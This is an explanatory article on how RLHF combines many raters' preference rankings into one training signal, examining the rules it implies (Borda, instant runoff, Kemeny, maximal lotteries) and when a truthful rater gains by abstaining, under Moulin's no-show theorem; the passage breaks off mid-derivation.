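# Strategic participation and no-show effects in aggregating human preference rankings for AI training

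## How do many raters' rankings become one training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' own outputs. Raters read two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developer fits a scoring model to their choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Raters often disagree, so their judgements have to be combined into one signal. Any procedure that does this is an aggregation rule, as is the method an election uses to turn votes into a result.

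Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has compared rules for combining rankings since the 1950s. Under some of these rules, a voter who ranks the options truthfully can get a worse result than if she had not voted. Theorists call this the no-show effect, and a rule free of it has the participation property. Whether the effect occurs in AI training depends on which rule the training uses. That rule can be hard to identify because it is usually a by-product of the statistical model and developers don't choose it directly.

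### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a language model already trained to follow instructions receives the prompt "Write a wedding toast for a colleague I barely know." It generates several responses, say A, full of jokes; B, warm and formal; and C, three plain sentences. A rater sees some or all of them and reports a preference. Everything she reports about this set of responses is her ballot, and all the raters' ballots together form the profile.

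OpenAI's InstructGPT project set much of the pattern for turning rankings into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the team used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time. The team then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so ranking four responses yields six and ranking nine yields 36. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

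The next step is to fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

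Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and r is the score. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the log-likelihood

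$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The sum runs over every comparison in the data set D, where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r is the one she rejected. If a rater does not participate, her terms drop out of the sum and the other terms do not change.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the field's name for the model in training, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The InstructGPT team subtracted a penalty from the reward, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy and π₀ is the model from which it started. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some developers skip the separate reward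 model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimisation, but this still pools the raters' choices into one sum.

### The rule inside the sum

The log-likelihood does not record who made each comparison. Suppose 100 raters compare toasts A and B, 60 prefer A, and no other data bear on the pair. The best-fitting score gap is then log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, which gives A a predicted 60% chance of being preferred. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters had been torn and each had leaned towards A with 60% probability, so the model cannot distinguish a firm minority of 40 from uncertainty shared by all the raters.

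The recipe treats all raters alike because it assumes that their choices reflect a single true reward, with some noise, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They argue that when raters in fact differ, pooling their choices amounts to a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of preference aggregation. Even InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, though that figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from taste rather than carelessness.

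*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) likens fitting one utility function to many annotators to a Borda count, a points-based voting rule, and this comparison has since become a standard reference point. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) generalise the idea in *Differential Voting*, where the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, determines the voting rule, so a different loss function would give a different rule. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, warns that the match with Borda can fail when some kinds of response appear in comparisons more often than others, or when the Bradley–Terry assumption is wrong.

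Engineering choices also settle questions that an electoral commission would debate in public, such as how much each ballot counts. The InstructGPT team found that the reward model overfit when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together and divided their total loss by the number of pairs. This gives a ballot ranking nine responses the same total weight as a ballot ranking four. The team did this to improve accuracy on held-out data. It is also a sensible way to weight ballots, though nobody seems to have treated it as a decision about voting.

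### Merging the rankings first

Conitzer and colleagues propose combining raters' rankings with an explicit rule. A jury of several raters ranks the same responses to the same prompt, the rule merges their rankings into one collective ranking, and the reward model is trained only on that ranking. They call this reinforcement learning from *collective* human feedback. In another version, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, simulates ratings for a representative sample of the affected population, and combines those ratings.

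Either way, the rule becomes something people can read, criticise and replace. A jury of real people also costs more. Lambert puts a single human preference at roughly a dollar or more in 2026, so a jury of 23 would cost roughly $23 or more per prompt.

A developer who goes this way has to pick a rule, and there is no obvious best one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that always yields a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair by looking at that pair alone must be a dictatorship of one voter. Every usable rule therefore gives something up. These are the ones that matter most here:

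- The Borda count gives a response one point for every response that a rater ranks below it. The sum over all raters is its Borda score, and the highest score wins.
- Instant runoff counts first places. It removes the response with the fewest, passes each of those ballots to its next remaining choice, and repeats until one response has a majority.
- A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in pairwise comparison. Some profiles have none, because majorities can run in a circle.
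- Ranked pairs copes with such circles by accepting majority preferences in order of their margins, largest first, and skipping any that would contradict those already in place.
- The Kemeny rule outputs the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, summed over raters.
- A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected pairwise majority comparison.

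A lottery is a less odd result when the vote is over a language model's answers, because the model already samples its answers at random. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question, giving a range of answers across responses may be fairer than always giving the same one.

### Twenty-three raters, three orders

Conitzer and colleagues give a small example in which the winner depends on the rule. Suppose 23 raters rank the three toasts. Four report the order ABC (A best, C worst), four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

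Under the Borda count, with three responses, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. A has eight first places and four second places, which makes 20 points. B has nine and six, which makes 24. C, the plain three-sentence toast, has six and thirteen, which makes 25. C wins by one point, although it has the fewest first places.

Instant runoff eliminates C first because C has the fewest first-place rankings. Four of C's six ballots then go to A and two go to B, so A wins 12 to 11.

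In head-to-head comparisons, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The ranked pairs method keeps the two wins with wider margins and skips A's one-vote win over B, which leaves B first, C second and A last.

| Rule | Deciding count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | C 25, B 24, A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | A 12, B 11 after C goes out | A, B, C |
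| Ranked pairs | C over A by 7, B over C by 3 | B, C, A |
| Kemeny | 30 disagreements; next best order has 32 | B, C, A |
| Maximal lottery | every rival lottery at best ties | B 7/11, A 3/11, C 1/11 |

Conitzer and colleagues give the orders for Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs; the counts and the rows for Kemeny and the maximal lottery can be calculated from the profile. Their three rules produce three different winners from the same honest ballots. The lottery gives its smallest share to C, the Borda winner. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 69 comparisons in these ballots would score C highest, as Borda does, so standard training would push the policy towards the plain toast. The example is designed to bring out disagreement, and all of these rules could agree on a more one-sided profile.

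### Where the election analogy strains

Each of the 23 raters above ranks every candidate, as voters do in a textbook election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compared social choice with RLHF and found that RLHF rarely works this way.

Each rater usually judges only a small fraction of the response pairs, so in voting terms nearly every ballot is incomplete. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 pairs, each compared by three to five of more than 6,400 annotators. On average, each annotator judged between 19 and 32 of the released pairs, or less than 0.1 per cent of them.

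Many items also have a single rater. In the ranking-based version of RLHF that Conitzer and colleagues take as their baseline, one evaluator ranks the responses to each prompt, so there is nothing to merge within a prompt. The aggregation happens across prompts, because a single set of parameters has to account for every rater's judgements. If one rater rewards jokes in a toast and another marks them down in a retirement speech, each judgement affects the scores of responses that the other rater saw. One rater can therefore outweigh the other even if they never judged the same item.

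RLHF also differs from an election in its outcome. It produces a function that has to score unrated responses to prompts nobody has yet written, and a policy trained on that function, rather than a winner. This makes it less clear what would count as a worse result for a rater, since by taking part she might get worse toasts but better tax advice. Dai and Fleisig separate generalising to new outputs from combining the preferences of people who disagree, and they judge that research has gone almost entirely into generalising. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws on their work to describe another mismatch with elections, in which the model changes while the data come in, so the list of candidates changes during the vote.

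### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Current practice in HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chip maker NVIDIA, goes part of the way toward a jury with a stated rule. Its annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or declared neither response valid. Wang and colleagues dropped any pair that received a "neither". From the remaining labels they kept the three that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number. They excluded pairs that came out at zero from reward-model training.

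That is an explicit aggregation rule, though it works on one pair at a time and is meant for quality control. If five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, the pair enters the data as +2, and the rule discards the ratings of the two who preferred the first response. The data set's high agreement statistic (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) is partly due to this filter, as Wang and colleagues note. Strength of preference is often lost too, since, according to Lambert, graded answers are usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

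Outsiders know much less about the largest commercial models. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside knows what mix of human and AI labels they use. As of 2026, he finds no open model whose developers have released both their full human preference data and their methods for collecting it. Any claim about which aggregation rule a deployed chatbot reflects is therefore partly guesswork.

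Cost leads smaller projects to drop human raters altogether, since a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an openly released family of models, describes preference data scored without human raters. A large language model graded more than 6.2 million completions from one to five on each of four aspects of quality, and the final score was the mean of the four. The aspects correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92, so averaging them made little difference. Because one model did all the grading, there were no separate raters' judgments to combine and no rater who could abstain.

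People can still take part in such a pipeline through the criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, collected a crowd's rankings of responses to contested prompts, along with the values behind those rankings, and turned the values into written scoring rubrics. Scores from the rubrics predicted human rankings outside the sample used to produce the rubrics. In the earlier *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour, and changed the Spec on some points where the two disagreed.

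## When does a truthful rater do better by staying away?

All 23 raters in the toast example handed in a ballot, and the rules differed only in how they combined the ballots. A rater can also decline to rank anything, and under a rule with the participation property she never gains by doing so instead of ranking truthfully. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, write this as a condition on a rule f:

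$$f(R) \succcurlyeq_i f(R-i) \quad \text{for every profile } R \text{ and every rater } i \text{ in it}$$

Here f(R) is the response the rule picks from profile R, and R − i is that profile without rater i's ballot. The notation x ≽ᵢ y means that x is at least as good as y in rater i's own ranking.

The condition doesn't require a ballot to help the rater who cast it, so a ballot that changes nothing is allowed. But a rule fails if it violates the condition in even one possible profile, however rare. The condition also assumes that the rule picks one response, which suits a jury choosing the best answer to a prompt. For a rule that outputs a whole ranking, such as Kemeny's, the condition applies to the response in first place. Comparing entire rankings instead can change whether a rater does better by staying away.

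### Two ballots that backfire

Instant runoff fails the condition with only three responses. Suppose 25 raters rank the toasts. Eight report the order ABC, seven BCA and ten CBA.

| | All 25 raters take part | Two ABC raters stay away |
|---|---|---|
| First places | A 8, B 7, C 10 | A 6, B 7, C 10 |
| Goes out | B | A |
| Final count | C 17, A 8 | B 13, C 10 |

The two absent raters rank B second and C last, so by staying away they get their second choice instead of their worst. If they had voted, their ballots would have kept A in for one more round and eliminated B, which could have beaten C. A would then have lost heavily to C.

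The definition concerns one rater leaving and two leave in this example, but the example still shows that some individual rater does better by abstaining. If one ABC rater leaves, A and B tie for last with seven first-place rankings each. If the tie-break removes A, B wins and that rater has gained by leaving. If it removes B, C still wins, and the next ABC rater to leave then gains.

Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams discovered the effect in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox. Hofbauer's 2019 doctoral thesis on the subject, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, reproduces their example with 1,610 voters and three candidates. A starts with 501 first places, B with 500 and C with 609, so B is eliminated and C beats A by 966 to 644. If two voters who rank the candidates ABC stay home, A is eliminated instead, and B, their second choice, beats C by 917 to 691.

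### Moulin's theorem

In the 25-rater profile, B beats A by 17 to 8 and C by 15 to 10, so B is the Condorcet winner, but instant runoff eliminated it in the first round. That elimination may seem to be the real mistake, since a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one would have chosen B whether or not the two raters turned up.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that this repair does not work in general. With four or more alternatives and enough voters, no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner satisfies participation. The theorem covers ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule from the rules applied to the toasts earlier. It does not cover Borda, which satisfies participation but can fail to pick a Condorcet winner. It also does not cover rules that output lotteries, for which "worse off" needs its own definition.

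Moulin's proof needed 25 voters. A later proof reduced the number to 21, and Brandt and colleagues then showed that the exact minimum is 12. They also found the minimum for two narrower families of rules, those that always choose a maximin winner and those that always choose a Kemeny winner. A maximin winner is a response whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. A Kemeny winner is a response that comes first in some ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings.

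| The rule always picks | Participation is possible with four responses | Participation is impossible with four or more responses |
|---|---|---|
| the Condorcet winner, if there is one | up to 11 raters | from 12 raters |
| a maximin winner | up to 6 raters | from 7 raters |
| a Kemeny winner | up to 3 raters | from 4 raters |

The middle column means that at least one rule of that kind works for small groups. A familiar rule may still fail below the threshold, as maximin does with seven raters. But Moulin showed that with three responses, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation for any number of raters.

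Allowing ties doesn't remove the impossibility, but it changes the number of raters at which it begins. That number is 17 if raters judge a tied set by its best member and 14 if they judge it by its worst.

### Why twelve raters are enough

A version of the proof is short enough to check by hand. It uses the participation criterion, which requires that when a rater joins, the winner either stays the same or changes to one she ranks higher, and that when she leaves, the winner either stays the same or changes to one she ranks lower. Otherwise she would do better by staying away.

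Suppose that, of ten raters, two rank the options ABDC, two DCAB, three BDCA and three CABD. Swapping A with D and B with C leaves this profile unchanged, so we only need to consider a rule that picks A or B. The case where it picks C or D is a mirror image. If two raters with the order ABCD then join, making 12, the winner must still be A or B.

- Suppose it is A. Let two BDCA raters leave, who rank A last, and let an ACDB rater join, who ranks A first. A must still win. But C now beats each of the other three by 6 to 5, so C is the Condorcet winner.
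- Suppose it is B. Let one DCAB rater and two CABD raters leave. Participation allows the winner to stay at B or drop to D.
  - If it is still B, let two BADC raters join. B must go on winning, but A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
  - If it is D, let one ABCD rater leave and three DCBA raters join. D must go on winning, but B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

Every branch of the proof ends with a Condorcet winner that the rule cannot pick without violating participation, and no branch needs more than 12 raters. The contradiction remains when there are more responses, because all the raters can rank the extra ones at the bottom, where a rule satisfying both Condorcet consistency and participation would never choose them.

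### How a SAT solver found the bounds

Brandt and colleagues found those ten ballots with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. For each profile they created four variables, one per response, each true if the rule picks that response. One group of conditions makes the rule pick exactly one response in each profile. Another makes it pick the Condorcet winner where one exists. The last group requires participation, which means that when a ballot joins a profile, the new winner must be ranked at least as high on that ballot as the old one. If the solver can satisfy all the conditions, its solution is a voting rule with both properties; otherwise, no such rule exists.

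The difficulty is that four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so 12 raters can produce 24¹² profiles, about 37 quadrillion. Brandt and colleagues reduced the problem by first considering only rules that depend on the majority margins between pairs of responses. The number of possible margin patterns grows by a factor of only about 1.5 with each extra rater. The problem for 15 raters still had 50 million variables and two billion conditions, but the solver took only 50 minutes.

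For up to 11 raters, the solver produced a rule in the form of a look-up table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 margin patterns. The listed winner is a maximin winner in 99.8% of the patterns and a Kemeny winner in 98%. Brandt and colleagues conclude that a committee of up to 11 people voting on up to four options need not worry about strategic abstention. This conclusion applies to a committee that votes using the table, but not to one that uses Kemeny's rule.

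For 12 raters, the solver found a contradiction, but only for rules based on margins. Brandt and colleagues then extracted a minimal contradictory set, a small group of conditions that would no longer contradict each other if any one were dropped. Its profiles used only ten of the 24 possible orders, and all of them contained the same four ballots. These patterns made it manageable to search over actual profiles. The contradiction still held without the restriction to margins, so the theorem applies to every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner. Readers can follow the proof by counting ballots, so they no longer have to trust the software.

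### Four raters and the Kemeny rule

The Kemeny rule fails with far fewer people. Suppose four raters report CBAD, DCBA, ADCB and BADC. Each order is the previous one with its last response moved to the front, so the four responses are in symmetric positions. Majorities of 3 to 1 form a cycle: A beats D, D beats C, C beats B and B beats A. Four rankings tie for the fewest disagreements, with ten each, and each puts a different response first, so the winner depends on the tie-break.

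Say it chooses D. The rater with the order CBAD has got her worst response. If she leaves, the majorities change as follows.

| Comparison | With all four raters | After CBAD leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | 3–1 | 2–1 |
| D against C | 3–1 | 3–0 |
| C against B | 3–1 | 2–1 |
| B against A | 3–1 | 2–1 |
| A against C | 2–2 | 2–1 |
| D against B | 2–2 | 2–1 |

The order ADCB now matches every majority except B's 2–1 win over A. It has six disagreements with the three remaining ballots, and every other order has at least seven. A is therefore the only Kemeny winner. The rater who left ranks A third and D fourth, so leaving improved her result by one place.

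The same argument covers the other three outcomes because the profile is symmetric among the responses. Whichever response the tie-break selects, the rater who ranks it last can get her third choice by leaving. No tie-breaking method can prevent this, and four is a realistic number of raters.

### How often it happens

None of this shows how often an actual group of raters would run into a failure. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory*, measured the share of profiles in which at least one voter could gain by abstaining, for six rules that always pick the Condorcet winner. The share depends on how the profiles arise, so they used five models of voters' preferences, which social choice theorists call cultures:

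- Under impartial culture, each voter's order is a uniformly random draw.
- Impartial anonymous culture gives equal weight to every way of distributing the voters among the possible orders.
- In the urn model, an order that one voter has drawn becomes more likely for the next.
- Mallows' model starts from one "true" ranking and makes orders less likely the more they differ from it.
- The spatial model scatters voters and alternatives at random over a square, and each voter prefers whatever is closer to her.

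Under impartial anonymous culture, exact counts were possible for small cases. A profile is a list of whole numbers giving how many voters hold each order, and linear inequalities describe the profiles in which some voter gains by abstaining. These profiles are the whole-number points inside certain many-sided solids. Ehrhart theory gives formulas for the number of such points as the solids grow with the number of voters.

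Copeland's rule, which picks the response with the most head-to-head wins and counts a tie as half a win, has a short formula. With three responses and an odd number n of voters, the number of bad profiles is

$$\frac{n^4}{192} - \frac{5n^2}{96} + \frac{3}{64}$$

For 13 voters, this is 140 of 8,568 profiles, or 1.63%, the highest share for any number of voters. Describing Maximin with four responses took 168 solids in 24 dimensions, and its share peaks at 0.55% with 14 voters. The simulations matched the exact counts almost perfectly, which is a good reason to trust them for larger cases where exact counting is infeasible.

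Hofbauer gives the full results in the thesis. Each figure below is the highest share found across the numbers of voters simulated. Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the response with the lowest Borda score.

| Rule | 4 responses, impartial culture | 4 responses, spatial | 30 responses, impartial culture | 30 responses, spatial |
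|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1.00% | 0.14% | 28.0% | 2.31% |
| Black | 3.92% | 1.62% | 5.12% | 7.70% |
| Baldwin | 3.92% | 0.40% | 35.4% | 2.54% |
| Copeland | 6.96% | 0.91% | 31.2% | 4.28% |

With four responses, the effect is uncommon under every model. With 30, its frequency depends heavily on how much the raters' preferences have in common. Under Baldwin's rule, about a third of profiles can show it when rankings are independent and random, compared with a few per cent when preferences have some spatial structure. Black's rule is an exception because random ballots over 30 responses seldom produce a Condorcet winner, so the rule usually falls back on Borda, under which abstaining never helps.

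A Condorcet winner offers some protection, which partly explains the difference. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner and a rater leaves. Her ballot supported every response she prefers to X, so without it those responses lose to X by more. Hofbauer uses this argument to show that under maximin a single voter cannot gain by leaving a profile that has a Condorcet winner. Still, he cannot fully explain why structured preferences lower the numbers as much as they do.

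Which culture resembles a panel of raters is a matter of judgement. Raters who compare answers to the same prompt usually agree on a good deal, as InstructGPT's contractors did, so the spatial and Mallows figures seem more realistic than those for uniformly random ballots. Agreement could be much weaker on contested prompts. The study omits ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule, the latter because its winners are hard to compute, so it gives no frequency for the four-rater failure above.

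As the number of raters grows, one person is less likely to be able to change the result, and for any fixed number of responses, the share of profiles in which someone gains by abstaining falls towards zero. Hofbauer also checked 315 real profiles with strict rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In four of them, someone could gain by abstaining under at least one of the six rules. This is reassuring, but he considers the data too thin for firm conclusions.

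Instant runoff can do much worse. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) simulates voters whose preferences follow positions along a line, such as a left–right scale. With eight to ten alternatives, the likelihood of the version of the paradox it studies (GNSP) can exceed 95%. The risk is greatest when the positions at both ends of the line are likely to attract first choices. The 25-rater example is a small case of this pattern, with B in the middle and nobody ranking it last.

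That figure should not be compared with the percentages for the Condorcet rules, because the voting rule and the preference model are different and GNSP seems to allow several voters to abstain together. The number of alternatives matters too. Hofbauer cites earlier work by Kamwa and colleagues on three alternatives, in which one-dimensional preferences made the paradox *less* likely under plurality with a runoff. With three alternatives, that rule works like instant runoff.

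A bad profile also does harm only if a rater recognises it or happens to abstain. A rater who sees nobody else's ballot would have to estimate how the others will vote. The 2026 paper finds that some voters can easily work out that abstaining is likely to serve them better if they know the positions of the alternatives and the distribution of voters. Paid raters rarely know that much about one another, although members of an organised group might.

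### A vote inside an AI system

At least one published AI system uses a rule to which Moulin's theorem applies. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps small groups find common ground on political questions. Each member writes a private opinion, and a language model generates 16 candidate statements meant to express the group's view. A reward model, trained on people's pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry assumption, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system merges the predicted rankings by the Schulze method and returns the winner.

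The Schulze method compares statements through chains of majority wins, and a chain is as strong as its weakest win. One statement ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues chose a method of this kind so that near-identical statements would not split the vote. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that voting happens at two levels, first in several rounds of simulated voting and then when the members themselves rank four of the resulting statements. The Schulze method picks the winner at both levels. They also note that the method selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. With four or more statements and 12 or more participants, there must therefore be sets of rankings for which someone does better by not voting.

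The groups in the experiments typically had five members, well below 12, but the bound of 11 applies to a purpose-built look-up table. The Schulze method can already fail with five people. Suppose four members rank five statements ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB and DEABC. The method leaves A, B, C and D tied, and an alphabetical tie-break picks A. Then a fifth member joins, whose honest order is EACDB. With her ballot, C beats D, D beats E, E beats A and A beats B, each by 4 to 1. This gives C a chain of 4-to-1 wins to every other statement, while no statement beats C by more than 3 to 2. C wins outright, although the fifth member prefers A.

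This failure depends on the tie-break. With a random tie-break, staying away would have given her an equal chance of A, B, C or D, and she might well have preferred to get C for certain. The profile is also invented, so although it shows that this failure is possible under the rule, it is no evidence that any participant in the experiments lost out by taking part.

In the Habermas Machine, a member also contributes a written opinion as well as a vote. The reward model supplies her ranking in the simulated vote, so the system may count an order she would not have chosen, even if she writes her opinion honestly. If she drops out, the language model works without her opinion and may write a different set of statements. Moulin's theorem assumes that the alternatives stay fixed as voters come and go, so it doesn't show whether she would prefer the new statements.

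## Why do some aggregation rules never punish taking part, and is reward-model training one of them?

The Borda count avoids the no-show effect in Moulin's theorem because it is an additive rule. Each ballot gives every outcome a separate score, and the rule picks the outcome with the highest total. A rater who submits a ballot cannot move the result to an outcome that scores lower on that ballot. The proof uses two inequalities and covers both Borda and the Kemeny rule, and part of it also applies to reward models.

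### Two inequalities

Write cᵢ(w) for the cost that rater i's ballot assigns to outcome w, and T(w) for the total cost on everyone else's ballots. If she stays away, the rule picks an outcome w that minimises T. If she takes part, it picks an outcome w′ that minimises T + cᵢ. So

$$T(w) \le T(w'), \qquad T(w') + c_i(w') \le T(w) + c_i(w)$$

Add the two lines, and the T terms cancel:

$$c_i(w') \le c_i(w)$$

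Switching from w to another outcome cannot lower the others' total cost, so the rule switches only if her own cost does not rise. This holds whether the outcome is a single response, a whole ranking or the weights of a neural network, and however the rule breaks ties. It also holds for a group that joins together, with the group's summed cost in place of cᵢ, although one member may then lose while the others gain.

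*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) extends the argument to rules that output lotteries. The strength of a rater's preference for lottery p over lottery q is defined as the chance that p gives her the better response, minus the chance that q does. When these numbers are summed over all raters, no other lottery beats a maximal lottery, so adding two inequalities again shows that no rater gains by staying away. Maximal lotteries also select a Condorcet winner with certainty whenever one exists, so they combine the two properties that Moulin proved incompatible for rules that name a single winner.

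A rule can satisfy participation without being additive in any useful sense. For example, a rule that ignores the ballots and always picks response A never punishes anyone for voting. But Brandl and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Among rules that always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists and whose output stays the same if every rater is duplicated, only maximal lotteries satisfy their form of participation.

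The inequality concerns the cost on the rater's ballot, which may or may not match what she wants. For Borda the two match well.

### Points that follow the ballot

Under Borda, a response's cost on a ballot is the negative of the points the ballot gives it. Points fall with every step down the ballot, so if one response gets at least as many points as another, the rater ranks it at least as high. Borda therefore satisfies participation.

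If two more raters with the order ABC join the 23 in the toast example, the totals become A 24, B 26 and C 25, so the winner changes from C, their last choice, to B, their second. Borda also gives them a stronger guarantee. In any pair of responses, their ballots add more points to the one they rank higher, so if it was already ahead in the collective ranking, it stays ahead.

Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for the rest, so a rater's ballot can give two responses equal points even if she prefers one of them. But if she gives w and w′ equal points, both inequalities become equalities. w and w′ then tie whether or not her ballot is counted, and a fixed tie-breaking order picks the same one both times.

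Instant runoff also counts points in each round, but a ballot's contribution in the second round depends on which candidate was eliminated in the first, and that depends on the other ballots. Ballots therefore have no fixed scores to add up, so the proof does not apply.

### Reinforcement

Additive rules also satisfy reinforcement, which means that if two groups of raters vote separately and both choose w, then w also wins when the groups merge. This is because w has the lowest total in each group, and so the lowest combined total. A developer who buys labels from two suppliers would probably expect this property.

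Reinforcement comes close to defining the scoring rules, which assign fixed points to each position on a ballot. *Optimal Voting* (2026) restates H. Peyton Young's theorem from the 1970s that a rule for choosing winners is a scoring rule exactly when it treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike, satisfies reinforcement, and is continuous. Continuity means that enough copies of one group outweigh any other group of fixed size. In 1973, John Smith published a related result for rules that output rankings.

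Participation is not a special case of reinforcement. If we treat a new rater as a group of one, reinforcement applies only when the others have already chosen her favourite. If they have chosen her second choice, the two groups disagree, and reinforcement does not constrain the combined result. Moulin, in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox*, gives rules that satisfy either property without the other.

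A rule can satisfy reinforcement and still punish taking part. One example is a points system that gives two points for first place, none for second and one for last. It satisfies reinforcement because it is additive. Suppose five raters report BAC and four report CAB, so that B has 14 points, C has 13 and A has none. If two raters with the order ABC join, they add four points to A and two to C, and C wins with 15. These two raters prefer B to C, so they would have done better by not taking part. The rule hurts them because it gives their last choice more points than their second.

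Maximin with three responses and a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation but not reinforcement. It always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists, and Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) proved in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that every such rule violates reinforcement once there are eight or more voters.

### A better winner in a worse ranking

The Kemeny rule is also additive, but it scores whole rankings. A ranking's loss for a rater is its Kemeny distance from her own ranking, the number of pairs on which the two disagree. The two inequalities therefore guarantee that the output ranking is at least as close to hers when she takes part as it would be without her.

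Yet the previous section's four-rater profile showed a rater getting a better winner by leaving. Both statements are true of the same ballot. The rater with the order CBAD faces two candidate rankings:

| Disagreements | DCBA | ADCB |
|---|---|---|
| With the other three raters | 7 | 6 |
| With her own order, CBAD | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Her ballot creates the tie, and in the case described there, the tie-break picks DCBA. Voting brings the ranking one pair closer to her own but puts D, her last choice, on top, so she would get a better winner by abstaining.

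Reinforcement likewise holds for Kemeny rankings but not for Kemeny winners. If two groups each get the same ranking, the merged group gets it too, but if they share only a winner, the merged group can have a different one. Suppose one group has seven ABC, six BCA and three CAB ballots, and another has eight ACB, seven BAC and seven CBA. Kemeny outputs ABC for the first and ACB for the second, so A wins both. Merging the 38 ballots gives BAC, so B wins.

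*Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) treats agreement on whole rankings as the weaker of two axioms, and the Kemeny rule satisfies only that one. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) showed that Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies this weaker axiom, a suitable form of Condorcet's principle, equal treatment of the alternatives, and respect for unanimous preferences.

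Whether a rater should care about the winner or the whole ranking depends on how the developer uses the output. If a jury picks one answer to show users, only the winner matters. If the merged ranking becomes training data for a reward model, as in the proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, every pair in it counts. Even then, Kemeny distance is a crude measure of what the rater wants, because it treats a swap at the top of the list as no worse than a swap at the bottom. She would probably care more about the top if the model will mostly produce the top response. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) uses the distance because there is no obvious way to tell how a voter compares two output rankings, and because methods that minimise total distance already assume that voters want a ranking close to their own.

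### Why a balanced Bradley–Terry fit follows Borda

Reward-model training also minimises a sum, so it looks like an additive rule. In one special case the resemblance is close enough to settle the matter. Suppose n raters each order all the responses to a prompt, so that every pair gets n comparisons, and suppose the model can give each response any score. Let n_ab be the number of raters who prefer a to b. At the best fit, a small change in the score r_a cannot raise the log-likelihood, which gives

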